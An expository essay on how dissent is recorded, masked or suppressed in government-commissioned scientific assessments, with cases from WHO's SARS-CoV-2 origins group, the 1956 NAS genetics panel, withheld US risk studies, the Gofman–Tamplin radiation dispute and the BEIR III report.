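# Dissent and suppression in government-commissioned scientific assessments

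## How official scientific assessments are made and where members can disagree

An official scientific assessment is a report that a government or intergovernmental body commissions from experts on what is known about a question, very often how dangerous something is. The experts form a panel, which may be called a committee, council or advisory group. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the international model to 1955, when the United Nations (UN) set up a committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988, and in 2025 the UN named the members of a panel on artificial intelligence. National governments run many more panels, on subjects ranging from food to road safety.

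A panel normally issues one text on behalf of all its members, and ministers, courts and journalists then cite it as the scientific view, but members don't always agree with it. Sometimes their disagreement is published. Sometimes the panel words its conclusions so that every member can accept them, and readers can't tell that anyone objected (masked disagreement). Sometimes an authority prevents a finding or an objection from being published. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know something about how such reports are produced, because somebody has the power to keep something out at almost every stage.

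### From the question to the release

Three sets of written rules show who holds that power. The first comes from the US National Academies, a non-governmental institution that Congress chartered in 1863 and that does most of its studies for federal agencies. *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), a reprint by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), contains the Academies' booklets on how a study runs. The second is the British government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021). The third is the *Terms of Reference for the Scientific Advisory Group* (2021), which the World Health Organization (WHO) wrote for SAGO, its group on the origins of new pathogens.

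An assessment starts with a question, and the sponsor (the body that pays) has most of the say over it. British departments set the terms of reference for most of their committees. At the Academies, staff negotiate a "statement of task" with the sponsor. The institution's governing board has to approve it and occasionally turns a study down as badly framed. A narrow question can keep a committee from making a finding. It also limits later dissent, because an Academies committee member who disagrees with the final report cannot raise anything outside the task.

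The sponsor of an Academies study may suggest committee members, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences appoints them, after staff have posted a provisional list for public comment. If the balance of views looks wrong, the usual remedy is to add people. WHO has more control over who serves on SAGO. It picks members from an open call, appoints them for two years at a time, and can end an appointment whenever "WHO's interest so requires". It also decides who serves again, and its *Public notice of proposed second term members of Scientific Advisory Group* (2026) listed 24 names for the term to 2028. Whoever controls membership can leave out a likely dissenter, or drop one later, and the finished report may look no different.

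Then the panel needs evidence, which it can rarely compel anyone to supply. In an extreme case, SAGO had no original raw data from any source, so its final report on the virus that causes COVID-19, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), rests mainly on published papers. WHO had asked several governments, including those of China, Germany and the United States, for more information but had not received everything it needed. When data that might support a member's view are missing, the view can fail without anyone overruling it. The British code partly addresses this problem. When a department withholds information, the committee's support staff should tell the chair and give the reason, and the committee may list refused requests in its report.

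The Academies and WHO deliberate in private to keep sponsors and lobbyists out and let people change their minds. But this is probably also the stage at which most disagreement disappears. At the Academies, individual members often draft separate sections, the staff help to combine them, and the committee revises the wording until it can sign the result. Most committees end up unanimous. The Academies warn members that explaining why they disagree may be more valuable than reaching "unanimous conclusions that are so limited" that they add little to anyone's understanding. In Britain, the staff who prepare the papers commonly come from the department that the committee advises, though the code requires them to be impartial.

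The National Academies then send the draft to outside experts for review, and the experts' comments reach the committee without names. The committee must respond to the comments but need not accept them, and a monitor checks the responses. Under the Academies' current guidelines, reviewers consider whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. Neither the sponsor nor the public may receive the report until it has passed review, a rule that also appears in the Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. An unsatisfied monitor can therefore hold up a report, which amounts to a veto, though it comes after a written exchange of reasons.

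The rules differ most over who approves and releases reports. At the Academies, the committee and the institution's officials sign off, and the sponsor gets no opportunity to suggest changes. At the IPCC, all 195 participating governments take part in approving the summary for policymakers line by line, and Velasco and colleagues note that this may affect what the summary emphasises or softens. WHO has full control over SAGO's reports, including whether to publish them. British committees are supposed to publish their final advice and to record the reasons when they don't.

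### What a dissenting member can do

A member who loses an argument within the panel still has several options, which differ widely in how much of the disagreement reaches the reader.

A footnote is the smallest form of dissent. It takes little effort, and the member remains an author of the rest of the report. The reader sees a name and perhaps a sentence of reasoning, alongside many pages of the majority's. A separate statement is a signed text, printed with the report, that disagrees with part of it. Academies committee members have a right to include one of up to 5,000 words in an appendix, and the introduction and table of contents mention it. The dissenter has to write the statement and submit it to the outside reviewers, but doesn't have to respond formally to their comments. A separate statement lets the reader weigh both arguments.

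Some members reject the conclusions altogether and write a minority report, a full alternative to the official one. This requires allies and a lot of work, and the members probably lose their colleagues' goodwill. Readers then have two reports on the same evidence, unless the official body declines to print the second and they never hear of it.

The British code allows members to dissent anonymously. Where consensus fails, the record should include the majority and minority positions and the reasons for each, with names only if the people concerned ask for them. Anonymity protects members whose employers might object to their dissent, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether an objection came from the panel's leading specialist on the subject. Once the committee has conveyed its position, all members, including those who dissented, "should support that decision" and avoid undermining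 the committee's authority.

A member who takes their name off the report loses credit for the work. Unless the reasons are published, the member's argument is lost too, since hardly any reader would notice a missing name without a note. Resigning has greater disadvantages. A member who resigns early loses access to the drafts and any right to a separate statement, and leaves the panel closer to unanimous. Resigning just before publication avoids some of this, but by then the member can do little to influence the report.

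The remaining options are to publish elsewhere or testify to a legislature. Both are outside the official process, and neither appears in the official report. A rival report on the same question, published outside the official process, is called a shadow report. Confidentiality is the main obstacle. SAGO's members must keep their deliberations strictly confidential, and WHO owns all rights in the work they do for it. British members may talk to the press in a personal capacity, but not about the committee's operations, outputs or confidential discussions, and the rules for public boards that the code cites mention liability for breach of confidence. Testimony has the advantage of a public transcript, but it can associate the scientist with whichever party invited them. How far a duty of confidence still binds a witness depends on the country.

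### The WHO group on the origins of SARS-CoV-2

Largely the same SAGO members have used two of these routes, an explained objection in a footnote and an unexplained withdrawal. In early 2021 a joint mission of international and Chinese experts, working on terms agreed between WHO and China, judged a laboratory accident in Wuhan "extremely unlikely" as the source of the pandemic. WHO then set up SAGO, with 27 members, to re-examine the evidence. Its preliminary report of June 2022 recommended further study of the laboratory hypothesis, and three members objected in a footnote, which *New WHO Report Affirms Need to Study SARS-CoV2 Lab Leak Theory* (Fletcher, 2022) quoted in full. Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, Carlos Morel of Brazil and Yungui Yang of China did not agree with including such studies, because in their view no new scientific evidence called the mission's conclusion into question.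 The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, replied that it was important to stay open to various hypotheses, according to ABS-CBN News' *Covid lab leak theory needs more research*.

The final report came out on 27 June 2025, after 52 meetings. The group found that the available evidence best supports a jump from animals to humans, and that it could neither rule out nor confirm a laboratory accident without information it had not received. Twenty-three members signed. A footnote to the author list records, without giving reasons, that Yang, Dedkov, Sowath Ly of Cambodia and Morel had asked to be left off it, and that Morel had also resigned on 13 June. WHO (2025) thanked "each of the 27 members" in its news release and did not mention the four. But CIDRAP's news round-up *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, acknowledged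 the resignation and the missing names at a briefing the same day and said he had expected some disagreement.

The footnote does not explain what the four members objected to. The obvious guess for three of them is that the 2025 report kept the laboratory hypothesis open and repeated the request for laboratory records, which is close to what they had opposed in 2022. There is no similar basis for a guess about Ly, whose name is not in the earlier footnote. The footnote would have been the same if the members had disagreed with the science, been pressured by an employer or a government, or been unhappy with some other chapter. SAGO's rules provide for minority opinions in the "meeting report", which goes to the director-general, but they do not give dissenters space in the published assessment, which Academies members can claim.

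The origin of COVID-19 remains an open question. In a *Nature* comment excerpted in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, the 23 signatories have since restated their position that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source. When US intelligence agencies reported in 2023, four of them and the National Intelligence Council favoured an infected animal, while the Department of Energy and the FBI favoured a laboratory incident.

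### Suppression and things that resemble it

The public record shows no suppression of dissent in SAGO. The missing names were left out at the members' own request, and WHO published the 2022 objection. Suppression, defined strictly enough to be useful, means that an authority stops a finding or a dissent from being recorded, published or heard for reasons other than its scientific quality. Several ordinary practices look much the same to the person affected.

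Some limits on dissent are editorial, such as the Academies' word limit on dissents and its ban on misrepresenting the majority, which apply whatever the dissenter has concluded. A panel may also hear a member out, find the data weak and leave the claim out of its findings. Some secrecy is lawful too. The Academies can close meetings that involve classified, proprietary or private personal information, and British committees may withhold advice on grounds consistent with freedom of information law.

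Any of these can be a pretext, so the reason an authority states is weak evidence of why it acted. It helps to ask whether the same rule would have stopped a statement with the opposite conclusion, and whether the authority gave its reason at the time, in writing, to someone who could dispute it. Some cases remain unclear even then, because keeping a document secret can be both lawful and convenient for the authority.

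It is similarly unclear why SAGO never received some evidence. WHO asked China for hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and safety documents and staff health records from its laboratories, but did not get what it asked for. This may be suppression of findings, though medical privacy might explain part of it, at least for the health records. Outsiders can establish that China withheld the material, but they can't establish why without a stated and testable reason. Tedros said that neither WHO nor SAGO had seen other governments' intelligence reports either. That secrecy is presumably lawful, but it left the group just as unable to check the reports' conclusions.

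### When a dissenter turns out to be right

Vindication means that later evidence, a reanalysis or an official inquiry has shown the dissenter to be right on the disputed point, though each of these tests can mislead.

The plainest evidence that a dissenter was right is that the predicted event happened. This is a good test of a prediction that something will happen, but a weaker test of a probability. Suppose a member puts the chance of some accident over ten years at one in five, and the majority puts it at one in a hundred. If the accident happens, the evidence favours the member's estimate by twenty to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the majority's by only about five to four (0.99 against 0.80). An accident can therefore come close to vindicating the dissenter, but ten years without one is only weak evidence that the dissenter was wrong.

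A second test is whether other scientists reanalysed the question and agreed with the dissenter. Their agreement is worth most when they had new data or a better method, and little when they reran the same disputed numbers with the same disputed assumptions. A third test is whether an official inquiry found for the dissenter. The inquiry's scope matters here because many inquiries examine how an agency treated someone, not whether that person's science was right.

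People tend to skip the words "on the point in dispute." If investigators traced SARS-CoV-2 to a farm that had supplied the Wuhan market, that would confirm the animal hypothesis, but it would not show that the three dissenters of 2022 were right. They had made the narrower claim that no new evidence justified further laboratory studies, and a study can be worth doing even if its result is negative.

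For a similar reason, a dissenter can be mistreated and still be wrong. Whether an authority behaved properly depends on what it knew and did at the time, not on whether the dissenter was right. An agency that suppresses a memo to avoid embarrassing a minister acts improperly even if the memo's calculations are wrong. A panel can also give a dissenter a fair hearing and 5,000 words in an appendix and still be wrong about the science.

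## Withheld risk studies in the United States, 1956–1974

In June 1956 the National Academy of Sciences published a study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, of what radiation from bomb tests, medical X-rays and future power plants might do to people. Federal agencies later based an exposure limit on it. Of the study's six panels, the genetics panel got most of the headlines, because its members had concluded that even the smallest dose of radiation can cause mutations that people pass on to their children, and that the harm rises in proportion to the dose. The panel's geneticists agreed on this linear no-threshold model but not on how much harm to expect.

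### What the genetics panel left out

The geneticists considered how many mutations the next generation would inherit if everyone in the United States received 10 roentgens (an older unit, roughly equal here to the rem used below) to the reproductive organs. The panel's published summary gave six members' answers. Their best estimates clustered around 5 million, and they thought the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The panel also admitted that some members didn't find this sort of estimate meaningful.

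Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, later studied the panel's letters and transcripts and reported in *LNTgate* (2017) that nine members had sent in estimates. James Crow, who tabulated them, dropped the three lowest. The remaining six still spanned a factor of about 750, but the published summary implied a factor of 100. Crow had warned the chairman, Warren Weaver, that the limits were so wide that readers would "not have any confidence in them at all". The panel then voted not to share the individual estimates with other scientists or the public.

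The philosopher John Beatty studied this panel in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). According to Dellsén's summary in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, the panel presented a joint position on how many mutations a given dose would probably cause, but withheld how much its members disagreed about the uncertainty and the right way to do the calculation. They seem to have feared that revealing this would weaken their authority on the main question. Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty on why experts might do this. They may think, as some parents do, that it is better to speak with one voice. They may also worry that open argument will make laypeople doubt that anyone knows the answer. This is a bigger worry for experts with no past successes to point to, and human radiation genetics had almost none in 1956.

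Calabrese goes much further than Beatty and accuses the whole panel of falsifying the research record to get the linear model adopted. The physicist Jan Beyea reviewed the same history in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* (2017) and concluded that the panel suppressed no calculations, that the evidence available at the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear response for mutations, and that Calabrese had misread some of the texts used to support the accusation.

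Beyea seems to have the better case on the model. In an earlier article also called *LNTgate*, Calabrese (2016) objected that the panel adopted linearity without any debate. If so, the members probably believed it, perhaps too readily, which is hard to reconcile with deliberate fraud. The missing estimates are harder to dismiss. There may have been a good reason to set three aside, for instance if they measured something slightly different, but readers should have been told, and Crow's letter shows that he was worried about how the numbers would look. Dropping the lowest figures also made the harm look larger and more precisely known. Calabrese isn't neutral, however. He argues that low doses can be beneficial, and the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose and response, though not this article.

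In 2015 the journal *Science*, which had printed the summary, refused to retract it. Calabrese responded to the editor's reasons in *Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine's "final" answer* (Atomic Insights, 2015). The editor had said, among other reasons, that nobody could now establish how trustworthy a 1950s paper was, and that many of the complaints concerned its quality rather than its integrity.

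Some panel members had their own grievance about the popular version that the Academy sent to public libraries. In *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences*, Calabrese and Giordano (2022) published letters from February 1960 in which four of them complained that the panel had never approved it. Staff of *Scientific American* had written it, and Weaver, who was not a geneticist, had accepted it in a hurry. It contained the claim that human mutations with observable effects "are believed to be universally harmful", and the Nobel laureate Hermann Muller was sure that every member had been shocked to read it. The four complained in private, nearly four years after the popular version appeared, when a staff member copied the sentence into a draft of the panel's next report.

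One disagreement was eventually published. Sewall Wright, a founder of statistical genetics, had been unhappy with Muller's certainty in 1956 but didn't press the point until the panel reconvened. The 1960 report included his essay as an addendum. Another member, James Neel, recalled in a memoir quoted by Atomic Insights that the 1956 report received far more attention and that Wright's essay went relatively unnoticed.

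### Three studies that officials held back

The geneticists had kept quiet about their own differences. In the 1960s federal officials held back whole studies with awkward results.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1957 it published WASH-740, an analysis by Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident a large reactor might have. WASH-740 put the toll at up to 3,400 deaths. Utilities were soon planning much bigger reactors, so in 1964 the AEC asked Brookhaven for an update. Brookhaven estimated up to 45,000 deaths, with damage over an area that might be the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC never issued a report on the new estimates. In 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the damage could be substantially greater than in the 1957 study, but gave no figures. Critics of nuclear power obtained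 the working papers only in 1973.

The AEC's decision to withhold the update looks like suppression. It had some scientific excuse, since the analysts had assumed an enormous release of radioactivity in unfavourable weather and had no good way to estimate how likely that was. But the AEC had published the 1957 study despite similar weaknesses, and it is hard to believe that it would have shelved an update that lowered the estimated deaths. That doesn't make 45,000 deaths a good measure of the danger, because the figure was an upper limit on the consequences with no probability attached.

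The supersonic transport (SST) was a passenger aircraft that Boeing was developing, mostly with federal money. Early in 1969 President Nixon's science adviser asked a panel under Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, to review the project. The panel recommended that the government stop paying for the prototypes. Nixon continued the project, and the White House kept the report confidential, even from Congress, where officials continued to defend the programme. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the SST, using public information about its noise and economics and not disclosing the report.

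Two environmentalists, one of them Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth, sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The government argued that the Act did not apply because the office holding the report was part of the President's staff. In April 1971, a federal appeals court ruled in *Soucie v. David* that the office was an agency covered by the Act because it also evaluated federal programmes in its own right. The court left a lower court to decide whether any of the Act's exemptions covered the report. The government released it that August, too late to affect Congress's vote in March to cut off the SST's money, though Garwin's testimony could have influenced that vote. The Anglo-French Concorde was a different aircraft, but its failure to recover its development costs supports the panel's economic doubts.

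The third case concerned 2,4,5-T, a herbicide used on American farms. It also made up about half of Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed over Vietnam. In the mid-1960s Bionetics Research Laboratories, a contractor for the National Cancer Institute, tested 2,4,5-T on pregnant mice and rats and found that it caused birth defects. Officials had early results by about 1966, but the public didn't learn of them until the autumn of 1969, after a copy of the findings reached scientists outside the government. The White House then announced restrictions. In 1970 the government suspended several domestic uses, and the military stopped using Agent Orange.

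Here the officials' motives are less clear. They could say that they were still checking the analysis, and the batch used in the experiments contained a good deal of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of manufacture. The makers of 2,4,5-T argued that the findings therefore didn't apply to a cleaner product. Later experiments partly supported this. Dioxin was by far the more potent cause of defects, though purer 2,4,5-T also produced them in mice at high doses. But the herbicide people were exposed to contained dioxin. About three years was a long time to check a result while spraying continued, and officials could have published a warning that stated their doubts.

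### Gofman and Tamplin against the Atomic Energy Commission

Unlike Garwin, who had a job at IBM to go back to, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked for the AEC itself, at its Livermore laboratory in California, where Gofman had directed research on radiation and health since 1963. Calabrese (2023) tells their story in detail in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*. He has little sympathy for their science, and he relies heavily on Gofman's recollections for his account of the laboratory's conduct.

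Gofman and Tamplin's dispute with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began with work they did for it on a claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout from bomb tests had killed about 400,000 American infants. Tamplin concluded that the number was at most about 4,000. The AEC welcomed the refutation but wanted it published in a genetics journal with a small readership. Gofman thought this was a whitewash, and Tamplin published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead.

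Gofman and Tamplin then turned to the government's limit on the public's average exposure, which was 0.17 rem a year and applied to nuclear power plants. The limit came from the 1956 genetics panel's recommendation that people receive no more than 10 rem from man-made sources by age 30. Medical uses took up about half of that, and the other 5 rem, spread over 30 years, comes to 0.17 rem a year. But the panel had been concerned with inherited damage and had made no estimate for cancer. Gofman and Tamplin made one, and Gofman presented it to a conference of engineers in San Francisco in October 1969.

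A person who receives 0.17 rem a year from birth accumulates about 5 rem by age 30. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rem raises the cancer rate by 1%, so 5 rem would raise it by 5%. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, so a 5% increase meant 14 more cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among the roughly 100 million people over 30. Gofman and Tamplin added 2,000 because children are more sensitive, which brought the total to 16,000. Soon afterwards they decided that each rem might do twice as much harm, and they raised the total to 32,000.

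Calabrese suspects that Gofman and Tamplin were aiming for a particular number, because in a later book they arrived at 32,000 in a different way, as a tenth of all American cancer deaths. He also notes that they gave no numerical basis for the 2,000. Their more important assumption was that the effect is linear. Gofman acknowledged that the hard data on people came from doses of about 100 rads and above (a rad is close to a rem for this kind of radiation), and he drew a straight line from there down to very low doses. Two Academy panels had advised in 1960 against doing this for cancer, but Gofman and Tamplin didn't mention their advice.

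Few people noticed the San Francisco talk. On 18 November Gofman repeated the argument to a Senate subcommittee and called for a limit at least ten times lower. This time it made national news. Livermore's managers told him he would need clearance for such talks and papers in future, because the AEC didn't want to be surprised. In December Tamplin submitted a talk for the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the managers cut much of it. Gofman told the organisers that Livermore practised censorship and that Tamplin wouldn't be speaking. The managers gave in, let Tamplin give the talk uncut and paid for the trip. This was attempted suppression by the definition used here, and it failed because Gofman was willing to protest openly.

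Congress held another hearing in January 1970, and the two men expected the AEC to send several distinguished critics. They wrote 14 papers in about three weeks to make their case first, and some of the work was poor. Charles Mays, whose data on bone cancer in dogs they had used, sent back one ten-page manuscript with 71 numerical mistakes marked in red, and complained that they had left out the results that didn't fit a straight line. Gofman later answered some of the points about arithmetic but was, in Calabrese's judgement, unresponsive about the omissions. Scientists outside the AEC also criticised the cancer estimates. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg called them "highly implausible", and Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought them ten times too high even on the two men's own assumptions.

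Gofman and Tamplin had more success politically. On 28 January 1970 Robert Finch, the cabinet secretary who chaired the Federal Radiation Council, wrote that they had raised a real question about the radiation limit and recommended a full review. The Council hired the National Academy of Sciences to do it. But before the work started, Cyril Comar, who chaired the Academy's committee, wrote that none of the leading radiation bodies agreed with Gofman and Tamplin, and that public concern had forced the committee to take up the issue.

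The committee reported in 1972. It estimated that if the whole population received 0.17 rem a year, between 3,000 and 15,000 more people would die of cancer each year, most likely about 6,000. The estimates are easier to compare as harm per unit of dose. If 200 million people each receive 0.17 rem a year, the total is 34 million person-rem (one person-rem is one rem received by one person), so dividing each annual total by 34 gives the harm per million person-rem. The table includes a figure from Victor Bond, one of the AEC's experts, who gave it as an upper bound and thought the true number was probably far lower.

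| Estimate | Extra cancers a year | Per million person-rem |
|---|---|---|
| Bond, upper bound | 3,400 cases | 100 |
| 1972 committee, most likely | 6,000 deaths | about 180 |
| 1972 committee, full range | 3,000–15,000 deaths | about 90–440 |
| Gofman and Tamplin, first total | 16,000 cases | about 470 |
| Gofman and Tamplin, revised total | 32,000 cases | about 940 |

The rows mix cancer cases with deaths, so they cannot all be compared directly. About 320,000 people a year died of cancer in the United States at the time, and a rate of 280 cases per 100,000 people would have meant about 560,000 cases a year, so nearly six cases in ten were fatal. On that basis, the first total of 16,000 cases corresponds to about 9,000 deaths, well inside the committee's range, and the revised total of 32,000 cases to about 18,000 deaths, somewhat above it. But Gofman and Tamplin also used 32,000 as a number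 of deaths, which was more than twice the committee's upper limit. The AEC's side was also wrong by the committee's estimate, since Bond's upper bound was lower than the committee's most likely figure.

The committee partly vindicated them. It rejected their estimate of 32,000 cancers but accepted their most contested step, which was to extend the straight-line relationship between dose and risk down to low doses. It also found the existing limit unnecessarily high, because society could get what it needed from radiation with far smaller exposures. In 1971 the AEC had already proposed design limits for reactors that were roughly a hundred times stricter than the old ones for people living nearby. However, nuclear plants had never come close to giving the whole population 0.17 rem a year. The 32,000 cancers were an estimate of what the rules would have allowed, but much of the public probably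 took the figure as a forecast.

Calabrese objects that the committee was full of supporters of the linear model, including Crow from the 1956 panel, and that it pooled the bomb survivors who had received the lowest doses in a way that hid a dip in their leukaemia rate. The overlap in membership is a fair reason not to treat the 1972 committee as wholly independent of the 1956 panel. However, its chairman, Comar, was initially hostile to Gofman and Tamplin and expected to find them wrong, which counts in favour of the committee's independence.

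Estimates of the risk have changed considerably since then. Around 1980, when the Academy published its next full report on the subject, the leading estimates were about a tenth of Gofman and Tamplin's, according to Calabrese. But Beyea (2012), in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*, notes that the risk estimated from the atomic-bomb survivors had risen tenfold since 1980. Since 1990, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most national regulators follow, has put the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert (100 rem). Applied to 34 million person-rem, that rate gives 17,000 deaths a year, nearly three times the 1972 committee's best estimate and close to the first total that Gofman and Tamplin announced. Given how they had handled the data, they were partly lucky. The calculation also still assumes that risk is proportional to dose. Beyea (2016), in *The linear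 no-threshold theory*, points out that this assumption now rests on cancer in large groups of people rather than on fruit flies, but scientists still dispute it below 10 rem, and the dose here is 5 rem.

Their genetic claim, that 5 rem per generation would raise the death rate by 5 to 50%, fared worse. Sewall Wright, whose doubts about Muller had gone unnoticed ten years earlier, wrote in a letter that the claim assumed that all disease was hereditary and that radiation caused all bad heredity.

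### Open records, open meetings and the case for going public

Congress had passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966. It lets anyone request a federal record without giving a reason, and an agency that refuses must justify the refusal in court. The exemptions include classified material and internal advice. The judges in *Soucie* added that the exemption for advice doesn't normally cover facts that can be separated from the advice. A court may therefore order an agency to release a risk study's estimated deaths even if the agency can withhold its recommendation. But a requester has to know or guess that a document exists, and the answer can come too late, as it did with the SST.

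The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of October 1972 applies to panels while they are still working. Besides these cases, Congress was responding to its members' findings that agencies were running a great many committees, that nobody had a reliable count of them, and that industry had privileged access through some. The Act requires each committee to have a charter and ends it after two years unless the government renews it. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may influence it inappropriately. Meetings are open unless the agency has a legal ground for closing them, such as classified material. A federal official attends and can adjourn them. The committee keeps detailed minutes, and the public can see its papers, subject to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act.

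An outsider could now learn that a panel existed, who was on it and what it had concluded. But FACA does not give members the right to publish a dissent, and the agency seeking advice still chooses the members, which has led to lawsuits over what "balanced" membership means. The act also would not have helped much with the 1956 genetics panel, because the Academy did not regard its committees as covered. In 1997 Congress gave those committees separate, lighter rules that still let them deliberate in private.

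Early in 1973, just after the Federal Advisory Committee Act took effect, Nixon disbanded the President's Science Advisory Committee, of which Richard Garwin was a member. Many observers attributed the decision partly to members' public opposition to the supersonic transport and to missile defence.

In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), which examines the SST and 2,4,5-T among other cases, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued that officials use confidential advice to lend authority to decisions that the advisers may have opposed. Congress and the public hear that eminent scientists have studied the matter but cannot check what they concluded. In their view, an adviser who keeps quiet then helps to mislead people. Primack and von Hippel wanted scientists to take technical arguments to the public when the government was misrepresenting them, and universities and professional societies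 to support those who did.

Officials may not confide in advisers who could testify against them, as Nixon's decision suggests. But the White House had rejected the SST panel's private advice, and Congress stopped the aircraft after a public fight. Garwin also showed that an adviser can speak publicly without leaking anything.

Gofman and Tamplin's case complicates the book's argument. Going public got them an official review of the radiation limit within about ten weeks of the first Senate testimony, but they relied on hurried papers that specialists had not checked. Both men eventually had to leave Livermore. Gofman returned to Berkeley without his generous research funding, and by his account the National Cancer Institute withdrew money it had promised. Neither the Freedom of Information Act nor FACA protected government scientists from such losses of work or funding.

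## Dissents printed inside official reports, 1979–2005

Gofman and Tamplin took their dispute over radiation limits to Congress. Ten years later, members of a National Academy of Sciences committee disagreed about much the same question, and this time the Academy printed the dissents of two members, including the chairman, in the committee's report.

### The report the Academy withdrew

In the autumn of 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Academy to update its 1972 report on radiation. The committee assigned to the update is usually called BEIR III, from "biological effects of ionizing radiations". Edward Radford, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, chaired both the committee and the subcommittee that estimated cancer risks.

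Radford told his side of what followed in a 28-page dissent in *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), a report by the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm. In October 1977 his subcommittee voted to assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose for every cancer except leukaemia. The Academy's staff wanted the work finished in 1978, so Radford didn't spend meetings on the arguments for the straight line, which the 1972 committee had already accepted. That was probably a mistake, because in mid-1978 every member received a readable copy of the latest figures on the atomic-bomb survivors, and they started arguing about the shape of the curve with only a few meetings left. The last full meeting was on 15 December. The Academy approved the draft in April 1979 and released it at a press conference on 2 May.

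The Academy then stopped distributing the report. A significant number of members had complained that the cancer section didn't reflect the range of opinion on the committee. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, appointed seven members to rewrite the section, and Jacob Fabrikant, a radiologist at Berkeley, led their discussions. The full subcommittee never met again. Its other members were asked for comments by post, and few replied. The new version came out in July 1980, with its preferred estimates based on a different curve, which gives a lower risk at small doses. Radford wouldn't endorse it, and neither would Harald Rossi, a radiation physicist at Columbia University, who thought even the new estimates were too high.

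Handler's covering letter to the head of the EPA, dated 22 July 1980, is unusually frank. He wrote that the report had "a troubled history" and that the Academy had accepted the delay because it didn't want to suggest a consensus where none existed. He advised the EPA that it could use the straight line if it wanted to be cautious, or the committee's preferred curve if it wanted the scientists' best judgement. But Handler presented the two dissents as opposite poles of the debate, which made the majority look like the sensible middle, and he didn't mention that "Dr. Radford" was the chairman. Readers had to learn that from the report's list of members or the head of Radford's own statement.

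Radford had some reason to feel that the Academy had overruled him, since nobody had rescinded the 1977 vote and the Academy could have shown the full range of opinion without changing the preferred curve. Still, this wasn't suppression as defined here, because Handler gave his reason in public, the straight-line estimates stayed in the report, and the Academy printed Radford's objections in full. This was a large improvement on the 1956 genetics panel, which had dropped its lowest estimates and voted to keep the individual figures private.

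### Three curves through the same point

Nobody on the committee doubted that 100 rad of X-rays or gamma rays causes cancer. But the EPA needed to know the risk from much smaller doses, at which any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from those that would occur anyway. The only way to estimate that risk was to fit a curve to the data from high doses and extend it to lower doses.

The committee considered three curves. For a dose D, the extra risk is *a* × D in the linear model, *b* × D² in the quadratic model, and the sum of these two terms in the linear-quadratic model. Whoever uses the linear-quadratic model has to decide how much weight to give each term. Edward Webster, a committee member at Massachusetts General Hospital, noted that one of the committee's fits assumed the terms were equal at 116 rad, which means that *a* is 116 times *b*.

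Suppose that 100 rad causes 1,000 extra cancers in some large population. For the linear model, *a* must then be 10. For the quadratic model, *b* must be 0.1. For the linear-quadratic model, 1,000 = (116 × 100 + 100²) × *b*, so *b* is about 0.046 and *a* about 5.4. The three models then predict these numbers of extra cancers:

| Dose | Linear | Linear-quadratic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rad | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
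| 10 rad | 100 | 58 | 10 |
| 1 rad | 10 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

The models agree at 100 rad but differ by a factor of 100 at 1 rad, so better data at 100 rad would not help to choose between them. The middle column is also uncertain, because it depends on the dose at which the two terms are equal. Radford cited calculations by the physicist Dudley Goodhead that put this dose anywhere from about 30 to 400 rad, depending on the type of radiation and the size of the target inside the cell. The prediction for 1 rad falls to 2.4 cancers if the two terms are equal at 30 rad and rises to 8 if they are equal at 400.

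Fabrikant (1980), in *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection*, told a conference in Jerusalem that the members disagreed about assumptions and interpretation, not about the data. That seems right, and the final report conceded that estimates at low doses depend more on the assumed curve than on the data. He also said, surprisingly for the man who led the rewriting, that the public attitudes of the time are the most important of several reasons why reports by different radiation bodies differ. Fabrikant (1981), in *Controversial Issues Confronting the BEIR III Committee*, repeated the point but added "probably".

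Rossi and Albrecht Kellerer had offered a physical argument for the squared term. They proposed that radiation does lasting harm when it damages a cell in two places close together. A single particle can damage both places, and this kind of harm rises in proportion to the dose. When two separate particles are involved, the harm rises with the square of the dose, because doubling the dose doubles the chance of each hit and so quadruples the chance of both.

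Radford accepted this for leukaemia. Most patients with one common type have a characteristic broken and rejoined chromosome, which takes two breaks to form. Solid tumours, such as those of the breast or lung, account for most of the cancers that radiation causes, but pathologists had found nothing similar in their early stages. Radford wrote that "the leukemia tail is still wagging the radiogenic cancer dog", because the seven members who rewrote the report had taken the ratio between the two terms from the leukaemia data and applied it to all cancers.

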